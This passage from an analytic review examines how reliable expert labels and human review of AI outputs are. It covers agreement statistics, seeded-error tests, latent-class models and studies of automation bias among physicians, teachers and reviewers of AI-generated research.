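| Planning an entire lesson | 0.50 | 32% | 56% |
| Planning a unit | 0.56 | 0 of 3 cases | 79% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that people shared a habit of applying these codes too cautiously. The right-hand column supports this, since the specialist often endorsed codes that people had left out. But if people were only too cautious, the codes they did apply should have been clear cases, and the specialist usually rejected those when a model had left them out. People may have understood the codes differently from the specialist, perhaps in a way they developed together, since they held three rounds of discussion and wrote a shared protocol before coding alone.

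The evidence about individual codes is indirect. The specialist chose between whole sets of codes, so a code could gain or lose support because of the others in its set. Most messages lacked codes from all three people, so the study mostly compares one person's choice with a model's and does not show the specialist overruling three people who agreed about the same message. The result for unit planning is especially uncertain because in only three cases did only the person apply the code.

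The largest limitation is that there was only one specialist. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the people, so their study shows that agreement and expert preference can diverge, not that the human codes were wrong. The specialist could also have favoured sets with more codes. The three models that did best against people used 1.64 to 2.10 codes per message, compared with the people's 1.52, while GPT-4o, which did badly, left 41 percent of messages without any code. The number of codes could explain part of this ranking but not all of it, because the specialist usually rejected some codes that only models had applied, such as "tiered scaffolding" (teaching support adjusted to students' levels). Having a second specialist judge some of the same pairs would show whether the preferences were reproducible, and comparing sets of equal size would test whether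 the number of codes influenced them.

### Uses that still need agreement

One argument for measuring agreement is that labels which change with the labeller can't measure anything precisely. Hesselberg and colleagues compare them to a thermometer whose successive readings differ by 3°C. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.25 and their errors are independent, one expert's ratings can correlate with true quality at no more than √0.25, or 0.50. Higher agreement raises this limit but doesn't show that the labels reach it. For the two labellers who follow tone, the same formula gives a limit of √0.64, or 0.80, but their labels' correlation with correctness is 0.

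Agreement is essential when a single person's label decides what happens to an output, because the result shouldn't depend on who labels it. It also matters when a team divides the outputs among its members. If a strict labeller gets one chatbot's answers and a lenient labeller gets another's, the second chatbot may look better for that reason alone. Researchers who want to repeat an evaluation next year need labels that a new team could reproduce. And if a company has published a rule for what its chatbot may say, part of what it needs to measure is whether the rule is applied consistently, even if the rule is a poor one.

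Agreement can also save work when errors are independent. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) had pairs of models from different companies transcribe French medical directories published between 1887 and 1906. The system accepts an entry if both models in a pair produce the same text and otherwise sends it to a person. If their errors were independent, models with error rates of 8.7 and 4.4 percent would both be wrong on fewer than 1 entry in 250. Transcription suits this method because a smudged name can be misread in many ways, so two unrelated mistakes will rarely match, whereas two wrong yes/no labels always do. Yi proposes having people check a random sample of the accepted entries, since a smudge that misleads both models in the same way would get through.

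Small expert checks of agreed labels can be reassuring. In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a machine-learning expert reviewed labels that two annotators had agreed on when identifying errors in scientific citations. The expert confirmed all of them in one part of the dataset and 83 percent in another. The second figure comes from a sample of only 15 citations, so the expert probably confirmed 10 of 12 agreed labels.

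Other uses need less agreement. A benchmark that averages many ratings can be reliable even if individual raters often differ, provided they don't share a bias. When the aim is to find dangerous answers, one physician who points out a real danger is enough, even if four colleagues miss it.

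## Testing whether labels carry information

Two people who judge answers by their tone can produce the same table of labels as two people who judge correctness. Telling the pairs apart takes something the table doesn't contain, such as knowledge of which answers are faulty or an assumption about how labellers make mistakes. There are five common ways to supply it:

| Test | What it needs | Main weakness |
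|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Sound outputs, and someone to plant faults in them | Planted faults may be unlike real ones |
| Items with known answers | Outputs whose quality somebody has already established | These may be easier than the rest |
| Repeated items | The same labeller, twice | A labeller can repeat a mistake |
| Later outcomes | Time, and a link from each output to a result | Many faults never come to light |
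| Latent-class models | At least three labellers who make independent mistakes | The model mistakes shared errors for the truth |

### Sensitivity, false alarms and likelihood ratios

To seed errors, a researcher takes outputs that seem sound, plants a known fault in some of them, and mixes these with the rest. The labeller isn't told which outputs contain a planted fault. Suppose an expert labels 200 outputs, 20 of them with a seeded error:

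| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seeded error** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Sound** | 6 | 174 | 180 |
| **Total** | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The expert flags 6 of the 20 flawed outputs, a sensitivity of 30 percent (95 percent interval about 15 to 52 percent), and 6 of the 180 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.3 percent. Of the 200 labels, 180 are right, the same number as if the expert had passed every output.

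The likelihood ratio measures how much a label should change one's opinion of an output. Each label has its own ratio:

likelihood ratio of a flag = sensitivity / false-alarm rate = 0.30/0.033 = 9

likelihood ratio of a pass = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.70/0.967 = 0.72

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the label carries no information. Multiplying the ratio by the odds of a fault before labelling gives the odds after labelling. If 5 percent of real outputs are faulty, the odds before labelling are 5/95, or 0.053. A flag raises the odds to 0.47, a probability of 32 percent, and a pass lowers them to 0.038, a probability of 3.7 percent.

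The expert's flags are therefore quite informative, but the passes barely are. Out of 1,000 real outputs, the expert would pass about 953, of which 35 (3.7 percent) would be faulty. That share would be 2.5 percent if the true sensitivity is at the top of its interval and 4.4 percent if it is at the bottom. Two such experts who made independent mistakes would agree on 92 percent of real outputs, although each would miss 70 percent of the faults.

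The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the 180 "sound" outputs may contain faults that nobody planted. If 5 percent of them (nine outputs) do, an expert with a sensitivity of 30 percent would correctly flag about three, which is half of the six apparent false alarms. Researchers should check every flag on an unaltered output before counting it as a mistake.

### How many faulty items a test needs

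An interval of 15 to 52 percent rules out a sensitivity of 70 percent, but not one of 50 percent. If there were only five seeded errors and the expert found two, the interval would be 12 to 77 percent, which would rule out neither value.

Suppose a researcher sets a pass mark and calls labellers careful if they find at least that many faults. The number of faulty items needed depends on how different careful and careless labellers are. To misclassify each kind only about 5 percent of the time, the researcher would need:

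| Careless labellers find | Careful labellers find | Faulty items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 7 |
| 30% | 70% | 15 |
| 30% | 50% | About 65 |
| 60% | 70% | About 240 |

In the second row, the pass mark is eight faults out of 15. The test also needs sound outputs, because a labeller who flags everything would pass any such mark, but adding more sound outputs doesn't make the estimate of sensitivity more precise. Seeding faults avoids the need to collect a large random sample and work out which outputs in it are faulty. If 5 percent of outputs are faulty, a random sample would need about 300 outputs to include 15 faulty ones and about 1,300 to include 65.

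### One hundred errors planted in psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used seeded errors to test AI systems that review scientific papers, but the method also works for human labellers. Litvak and the AI model Claude listed 62 kinds of error found in experimental psychology, from faulty statistics to unjustified causal claims. They then planted ten errors in each of ten published papers.

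The models found nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made the test harder over several rounds, partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. The sentence deleted from one paper, for example, explained how the researchers calculated their main outcome. A language model then compared each system's comments with the list of planted errors.

The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. One was the removal of a paper's preregistration details (the record of its plans before data collection) and its statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. No system flagged either as missing, though Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about them.

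Omissions matter just as much as false statements in AI outputs, as with the chatbot that didn't mention emergency care for a newborn. A seeded test that contains only false statements doesn't measure whether labellers notice omissions. If a test contains both, its overall sensitivity figure depends on the proportion of each. Suppose a labeller finds 80 percent of false statements but only 20 percent of omissions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a sensitivity of 50 percent, but if 90 percent of the faults in real outputs are omissions, the labeller will find 26 percent of those faults.

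Litvak spread the errors evenly across categories and doesn't know how common each category is in real papers. Litvak also made the errors harder until the models missed some, so the score of 71 partly reflects the chosen difficulty. The score can help compare systems if the gaps between them are large, but it doesn't estimate how many real errors GPT-5.5 would find.

Litvak did not measure false alarms either. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors but made 512 comments, so as many as 441 were about something else. Some of these probably identified flaws in the original papers and some were probably wrong, but nobody checked. The eleven systems that Litvak ranks made 3,641 comments in total, or 364 per paper, including duplicates. An editor who received them all might not find the 93 planted errors any more easily than by reading the papers.

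False alarms can make up a large share of flags even when a system detects errors well. Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on errors in emergency radiology reports. It detected 95 percent of errors in a test set from independent institutions, but in real use only 56.5 percent of its flags were correct, which implies about 90 false alarms alongside the 117 true errors it found. That isn't necessarily a poor result. If 5 percent of reports contained an error, a system that caught 95 percent of those and wrongly flagged only 4 percent of error-free reports would also be right about 56 percent of the time when it flagged one. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are.

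### Errors planted in clinical trial reports

In October 2026, Brian and colleagues published a preprint comparing 15 language models with people at finding methodological errors planted in clinical trial reports. The models found between 53 and 96 percent of the errors and the people found 27 percent, according to *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report from Geekweek Interia. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found up to 99 percent in newer papers.

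The human figure of 27 percent comes from a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers read three papers without knowing that they contained planted errors. Models may have seen those papers, or descriptions of their errors, in training, so Brian and colleagues planted the same 14 types of error in trials published in 2026, according to the Russian news article *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Gomenyuk, 2026). The models' high scores on the newer papers make memorisation an unlikely explanation, but the human figure applies only to the older papers.

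Two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. Anthropic makes both of these models and the top-scoring model. A fixed key leaves less room for favouritism than an open judgement of quality, but having people score a sample would be a useful check.

The gap between 27 and 96 percent is too large for these details to explain, and it is strong evidence that current models find this kind of error far more often than those reviewers did. It is weaker evidence about reviewing as a whole. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that the experiment has little in common with the usual review of life science papers. Reviewers also judge whether a question is worth asking and whether the evidence answers it, and faults of that kind are hard to plant by editing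 a few sentences.

### Known answers and later outcomes

Researchers can avoid artificial faults by using real outputs whose quality they already know, for example from checking a drug dose against a reference book or a proof with a computer. These outputs may be easier to judge than the rest. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers nearly always marked down answers to the wrong prompt but overlooked many factual errors. An answer key also reflects only its writer's standard when experts disagree about what the standard should be, as the three psychiatrists did.

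Later outcomes can sometimes show whether a label was correct. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could find critical problems in papers that had since been withdrawn from a preprint server. These errors were real and serious enough for somebody to act on. But papers that remain on the server aren't necessarily sound, so withdrawals are a better guide to sensitivity than to false alarms. The errors that lead to withdrawal may also be easier to notice than others.

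Outcomes are less useful for checking labels on advice. If dangerous advice about a baby's fever harms one baby in 100, a clinician who approves 50 dangerous answers, each read by one parent, will probably never hear of any harm. When labels determine which outputs people use, outcomes also can't show whether a reviewer was right to block an answer, because nobody acts on it. A team can have other experts check a random sample of blocked outputs, but that again relies on expert judgement.

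### Asking the same labeller twice

If a labeller gives the same output different yes/no labels on two occasions, one of the labels must be wrong, assuming the question has a right answer. A labeller who changes 20 percent of their labels on a second reading was therefore wrong on at least 10 percent of labels across both readings. Repeating items requires no answer key, but it gives only a minimum error rate, because a labeller who passes every output never changes a label, even if many of those labels are wrong.

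Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) write in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks of generated text have no data on how consistent their human labellers are with themselves. They ran three automated graders three times each with the same instructions to measure their consistency. When the graders judged whether summaries were consistent with their source, alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they compared chatbot conversations, even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61 percent of the time, though newer models may be more consistent.

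Turning off the randomness in a grader's output makes its labels repeatable, but it didn't make the graders more accurate. Qwen 3's accuracy, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries, was 79.2 percent without randomness and 79.4 percent in an average run with it. Taking the majority label from three runs gave 80.6 percent.

Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times, and the repeats found no additional errors. Combining different models raised the number found from 71 to 91. So each model tended to miss the same errors on every run, which a consistency test would not have revealed.

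Human annotators may also remember their first answer when they label an output again. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives this as the reason for testing reliability with different people. Leaving several weeks between the two labels helps, and so does hiding the repeats among new outputs.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Latent-class models estimate labellers' accuracy without an answer key. The approach goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), whose model assumes that each output has a true category, which nobody observes, and that each labeller has a set of error rates, such as a 70 percent chance of passing a faulty output. It also assumes that, among outputs in the same true category, one labeller's mistakes are unrelated to another's. A computer then searches for the error rates and true categories that best explain the labels.

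A simplified case shows how this can work. Suppose that half the outputs are correct and that each labeller is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones. If two labellers have accuracies a and b and make independent mistakes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Suppose there are three labellers. Anna and Ben agree on 82 percent of outputs, and Carl agrees with each of them on 74 percent. The left side of the equation is 0.64 for Anna and Ben, and 0.48 for each pair that includes Carl. Multiplying the values for the two pairs that include Anna and dividing by the value for Ben and Carl gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so Anna is right 90 percent of the time. The same steps give 90 percent for Ben and 80 percent for Carl.

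The method needs at least three labellers, because two give only one equation for two unknown accuracies. It also works only if most labellers do better than chance, since accuracies of 10, 10 and 20 percent would produce the same agreement as 90, 90 and 80 percent.

The method fails when labellers share errors. If Anna, Ben and Carl all judge answers by how confident they sound, which is unrelated to correctness, they could agree exactly as often as before. The model would still estimate their accuracies at 90, 90 and 80 percent, but these figures would measure how well they detect a confident tone, and each labeller would be right about correctness only half the time.

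The failure is worse if only Anna and Ben follow tone and Carl judges correctness with 90 percent accuracy. Carl then agrees with each of the others on half the outputs, so the model treats his labels as guesses and would discard them, even though they are the only useful ones. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a related example in which two of three AI labellers tend to make the same mistakes. In that example, a method that assumes independence predicts the wrong label even when it uses each labeller's true error rates.

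Shared errors are common among AI models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine automated graders with an answer key and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. It converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of graders / (1 + (number of graders − 1) × correlation)

The nine graders therefore provided as much information as 9/4.13, or 2.18, independent ones. With the same correlation, adding more graders could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The researchers needed an answer key to calculate this correlation, which latent-class models are meant to replace.

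*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption of independence because language models share training data and methods. Without that assumption, agreement gives only a range of possible accuracies. On the 18 percent of outputs where Anna and Ben disagree, exactly one of them is right. On the other 82 percent, they are either both right or both wrong, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 9 to 91 percent.

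The choice of model also matters when errors are independent. Dawid and Skene's model ignores differences in difficulty between outputs. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative, GLAD, which estimates a difficulty for each output and a single ability for each labeller. But GLAD assumes that a labeller misses faulty outputs and wrongly flags sound ones at the same rate, which is a poor fit for safety labels. The expert in the 200-output example missed 70 percent of faulty outputs and wrongly flagged 3 percent of sound ones. For ratings, *AGORA* (2026) points out that Dawid and Skene's model assigns every output to one of a few quality levels, which is wrong if quality varies continuously.

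Latent-class models are still useful for combining labels from people who vary in skill, and for finding labellers whose work may need checking. A small set of items with known answers can show whether the estimated accuracies are believable. If the model estimates Carl's accuracy at 50 percent but he gets 18 of 20 known items right, the labellers probably aren't making independent mistakes.

### What a report on expert labels should publish

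Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a survey in which only 18 percent of 135 papers reported any analysis of agreement. Even when a paper does report it, a high overall figure can hide low agreement on one kind of item. Artstein describes a study in which four people rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for direct answers, but only 0.097 for evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The raters agreed that evasive replies were generally incoherent, which kept the overall figure high, but they barely agreed on which ones were less coherent than others. Artstein therefore recommends reporting agreement separately for each kind of item.

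A report that lets readers judge what expert labels are worth would include:

- the labellers' qualifications, their rubric, and whether they could see one another's labels or an AI's suggestions
- the full table of labels from before any discussion, along with the number of outputs the researchers left out and why
- agreement for each category and each kind of output, with an interval and the exact name of the coefficient
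- how many faulty and sound outputs the labellers saw in a test with known faults, and how many of each they flagged
- how the researchers obtained the known faults, with separate results for omissions and false statements
- how often labellers repeated their own label, and how long they waited between the two readings
- the likely share of faulty outputs in normal use, and the chance that an output is faulty after a flag and after a pass

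Many teams can't afford all of this. The counts from a test with known faults are probably the most valuable addition to the table of labels, because readers can combine them with their own estimate of how common faults are. For example, at a hospital where 1 percent of outputs are faulty, a pass from the expert in the 200-output example would lower the chance that an output is faulty to 0.7 percent.

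## Whether expert reviewers catch AI errors

In a seeded test, finding faults is the whole task. A reviewer starts from a finished answer, which is usually right, and decides whether to change it. This can go wrong in two ways. Automation bias is undue deference to a machine's answer, and it lets faulty outputs through. Over-correction is the opposite mistake, in which the reviewer changes an output that was right. The effect of review on accuracy depends on both:

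change in accuracy = (share faulty × share of faults corrected) − (share sound × share of sound outputs spoiled)

Suppose an AI gets 10 percent of cases wrong and a reviewer corrects 60 percent of those errors. The corrections add 6 percentage points of accuracy, so review breaks even if the reviewer also makes 6.7 percent of the correct outputs wrong. If the AI's error rate falls to 1 percent, the break-even point falls to 0.6 percent. A reviewer who used to improve accuracy may then reduce it, even with the same skill as before. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, though a missed heart defect usually matters more than an unnecessary scan.

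### Physicians and an AI that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI's recommendation for each. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. They then edited its recommendations by hand so that 90 percent were correct for the first ten sounds, 60 percent for the next ten, 50 percent for the third ten and none for the last ten.

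The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. The AI made only one error in the first block, and accepting every recommendation would have scored 90 percent, so the physicians' review lowered accuracy by about nine points. Depending on how often they caught that error, the physicians contradicted between 10 and 21 percent of the correct recommendations. They over-corrected, although a physician who heard a murmur could not have known that the AI was more accurate on that sound.

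In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy was also their sensitivity to AI errors. They rejected 58 percent of the recommendations, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. This was much better than the AI's own accuracy of zero, but worse than the physicians' unassisted judgement. Half of them had classified each sound before seeing the recommendation, and their first answers were more accurate than their final ones.

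Schlicker and colleagues also paired each sound in the last block with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. The mismatch probably doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, because the physicians' first answers, given with the same mismatched pictures, did not get significantly worse.

Only six physicians (12.5 percent) volunteered afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5 percent) reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes. Both figures appear to come from written answers coded by two researchers, with a kappa of about 0.55 before they resolved their disagreements, so the exact counts depend partly on the coders. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 out of 5. The physicians who answered first became less confident in those answers, although the answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and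 colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, which *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes as a design that deliberately slows people down so that they think analytically.

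Judging before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, physicians who judged first got 52 percent of sounds right in their final answers, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation at the start. The published averages and spreads imply a 95 percent interval of about −2 to 27 points for this 13-point gap, so the trial is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit in that block but weak evidence of harm. The two groups scored about the same over all four blocks, which suggests that judging first was slightly better while the AI was still partly reliable. Judging first protects against a wrong recommendation only if reviewers keep their first answer, and many of these physicians gave up correct ones.

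Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But it cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods were least effective for participants who didn't enjoy effortful thinking. The most effective designs can also be the most frustrating to use, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes, so a clinic may struggle to keep using them.

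The physicians' first answers were also the only measure of their unassisted accuracy in the heart-sound trial. Without those answers, nobody could have known that the AI was making the physicians less accurate.

### What the 22 percent in the teachers' experiment measures

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with each of its five answers already marked correct or incorrect. In some versions four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested 5 was too harsh. In others only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers chose at random whether to attribute the 5 to a colleague or to an AI. They then measured the gap between the teacher's own mark and the fair one:

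| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap if from a colleague | Average gap if from an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

The 22 percent figure applies only to the harsh mark. The average gap for that mark was 1.39 points when it came from a colleague and 0.20 points, or 14 percent, larger when it came from an AI. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics raises the difference to 0.30 points, or 22 percent of 1.39, with a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 36 percent. The percentage measures the difference in average gap, not how many more errors teachers missed or what share of them deferred to the AI. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points, so the average teacher left 46 percent of the error uncorrected when it came from a colleague and 53 percent when it came from an AI.

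This is automation bias, and the experiment contains no evidence of over-correction. Every suggested mark was wrong, so the experiment could not test whether teachers would change a correct one. Teachers also did not correct the AI significantly more than a colleague when the mark was too lenient. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is too broad, because attributing the mark to AI rather than a colleague made a clear difference only when the mark was too harsh. The direction of the error mattered more than its supposed source. Teachers left over 60 percent of the lenient error uncorrected under either label.

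Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers believing that the AI was more able than human graders. However, teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient versions, and they gave these ratings only after choosing a mark. The explanation is therefore doubtful, though random assignment makes the effect itself credible. The effect was largest among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, but the intervals for some of these groups overlap.

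Finding the fair mark required only counting the correct answers and doubling the total. That makes the deference striking, but it also makes the experiment unlike most real reviewing, where the expert has to work out which answers are correct.

### Refusals that count as successes

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports what looks like the strongest result in favour of human review. An AI system carried out 280 social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In 100 of them, language models did everything. In another 100, fixed computer code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. Three experts then judged whether each study was feasible, whether its method could support a causal claim, and whether its text matched its results. They found critical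 failures in 72 percent of the studies done entirely by language models and 16 percent of those with fixed code and human approval.

The second figure depends on how Zhu and colleagues counted refusals. If the person at a gate refused to publish because of a flaw, they recorded a success, since no unreliable claim got out. Yet 35 of the 100 controlled studies failed the causal criterion alone. At least 19 of those don't appear among the 16 failures, so people must have stopped at least that many studies at the gates. This changes the comparison:

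| | AI alone | With fixed code and human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 72% | 16% |
| Had at least one critical flaw | 72% | At least 35% |
| Released studies that were flawed | 72% | At least 20% |
| Sound studies released, per 100 started | 28 | At most 65 |

The controls therefore cut the share of studies with a flaw by about half at most, but they cut the share that Zhu and colleagues count as failures by more than three quarters. Their count is reasonable for measuring whether bad research reaches readers, because stopping it is a reviewer's job. But it excludes sound studies that a reviewer wrongly refuses, so someone who rejected every study and cited a flaw each time would have a failure rate of zero. To judge the gates, one would need to know how many refused studies were sound. The three experts were also supposed to judge without knowing which system had produced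 a study, but only the controlled system could produce a record that ended in a refusal, so a refusal could have revealed the system.

The other 80 studies separate the effect of the human gates from that of the fixed code, with 20 studies in each combination:

| Failure rate | No human gates | Human gates |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model handles the data** | 70% | 45% |
| **Fixed code handles the data** | 35% | 20% |

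Fixed code halved the failure rate without any human approval. Averaged over both rows, the gates lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points (95 percent interval about −1 to 41). They probably helped, but the samples are too small to be sure. Refusals again count as successes.

The refusal to publish one of the system's studies shows how a gate can work. The study compared rural and urban residents to find out whether a Chinese health insurance scheme reduced inflammation, which assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the scheme. A standard check in the fixed code showed that they were already diverging before it began. Early AI-written drafts played the problem down, but later rounds of automated review treated it as more serious. The person at the last gate, who had the test result to go on as well as a fluent draft, refused to publish.

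Zhu and colleagues didn't compare their system with researchers working without AI. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for a related task, assessing whether social science research can be reproduced. People with AI did better than teams led by AI but no better than people alone.

### One lookup or nine

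Reviewers rarely have time to check everything. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested what limited checking does, but with an AI model as the reviewer, so the results say nothing directly about people. The model received short financial briefs with nine figures about three companies, some with one wrong figure planted in them. It could look up lines in the companies' official filings, one at a time. Lijo set the number of lookups and gave the model 25 faulty briefs at each level:

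| Lookups | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

With one lookup, the model picked the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance, so it had some ability to spot a suspicious figure. It found none of the faults by reading alone.

In another part of the experiment, the model chose how much to check. Twelve of the 40 briefs (30 percent) contained an error. When Lijo told the model the true rate, no errors got through. When he told it that only 3 percent of briefs were faulty, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and let 9 of the 12 errors through. The model corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only when it had not looked up such a line. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the model called the 3 percent figure unverified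 and then checked nothing.

Lijo also calculates how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a fault takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. If a hidden fault is equally likely to turn up in any minute of checking, the share of faults still hidden after V minutes is e^(−V/5). Further checking takes more time than it saves once the share of drafts that still contain a fault falls below 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85 percent.

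- If 10 percent of drafts are faulty, the reviewer should spend 12 minutes on each.
- If 2 percent are faulty, the reviewer should spend 4 minutes.

In both cases 0.85 percent of drafts go out with a fault, so the better AI saves time without making the released work more reliable. If 10 percent of drafts are faulty but a reviewer believes only 1 percent are, the reviewer would check for less than a minute, and about 8.5 percent would go out with a fault. The AI reviewer followed this theory only roughly. It checked more when the stated error rate was higher, but 96 percent of its reviews covered either every line or none.

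The nearest human parallel Lijo offers is an experiment on a business problem that researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 38 minutes on average and 84.5 percent got the right answer, compared with 31 minutes and 70.6 percent for consultants with GPT-4. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted the model too much, or thought that avoiding a mistake in an experiment wasn't worth more effort.

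Thorough checking can also achieve nothing when the drafts contain no errors. The model that drafted Lijo's briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them. In a separate comparison, the reviewer checked every line of 20 unaltered drafts and had nothing to correct. This two-model process cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone.

### How far single tasks generalise

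Most of these tasks are simpler than reviewing open-ended outputs. A heart sound has two possible labels, a mark is one number, and a brief has nine figures that someone can look up. Advice to a patient may contain dozens of claims and omit the most important one. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which physicians editing AI-drafted replies to patients missed, on average, two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

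Review of free text can work much better than that. *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. This is plausibly because clinicians can check the notes against their memory or a recording of the consultation. Similarly, the person who refused the insurance study had a statistical test, and Lijo's reviewer had the filings. The physicians in the heart-sound trial had only their own hearing to check the AI's answer. However, *For the record* also warns that omissions from notes are particularly hard to spot.

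Whether reviewers defer too much to AI or over-correct it also varies between tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of people reading mammograms from about 80 percent to between 20 and 46 percent. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, by contrast, the AI correctly identified every severe case of a narrowed heart valve. The cardiologists had misdiagnosed 20.6 percent of these cases on their own, and the AI's help hardly changed their reporting, particularly among the most experienced. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted more of its suggestions. Training all hospital staff to be more sceptical of AI might therefore help the mammogram readers but harm the cardiologists' patients.

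Laboratory results could overstate or understate how well reviewers do at work. The AI was wrong about half of the heart sounds overall, and every mark in the teachers' experiment was wrong. Faults are usually much rarer in ordinary use, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Real reviewers may also be tired or short of time, but they usually know more about the case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that information about the patient improved radiologists' diagnoses, while AI predictions did not improve them uniformly.

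One trial in ordinary clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that physicians copied a chatbot's reports on their patients. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had received the reports from those of physicians who had not. The physicians may have exercised their own judgement, or the reports may have made little difference to them. The trial didn't plant errors in the reports, so it can't show whether the physicians would have caught one.

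## Conditions under which expert review is real oversight

Expert review is real oversight to the extent that it stops or corrects faulty outputs that would otherwise have gone through. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors privacy in EU institutions, uses a similar test in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It calls oversight "effective" if human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The number of faults that review stops is a product of five terms:

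faults stopped = outputs × fault rate × share reviewed × sensitivity × share of flags acted on

Reviewers also flag sound outputs by mistake, and acting on those flags does harm:

wrong overrides = outputs × (1 − fault rate) × share reviewed × false-alarm rate × share of flags acted on

net benefit = faults stopped × harm per fault − wrong overrides × harm per wrong override

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports for a hospital, and 5 percent of them are faulty. Experts review 90 percent of all the reports. Of those they review, they flag 60 percent of the faulty ones and 3 percent of the sound ones, and the hospital acts on 80 percent of the flags. Review then stops about 22 of the 50 faulty reports and wrongly changes about 21 sound ones. If missing a faulty report does five times as much harm as wrongly changing a sound one, the net benefit is the same as stopping about 17 faulty reports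 without changing any sound ones.

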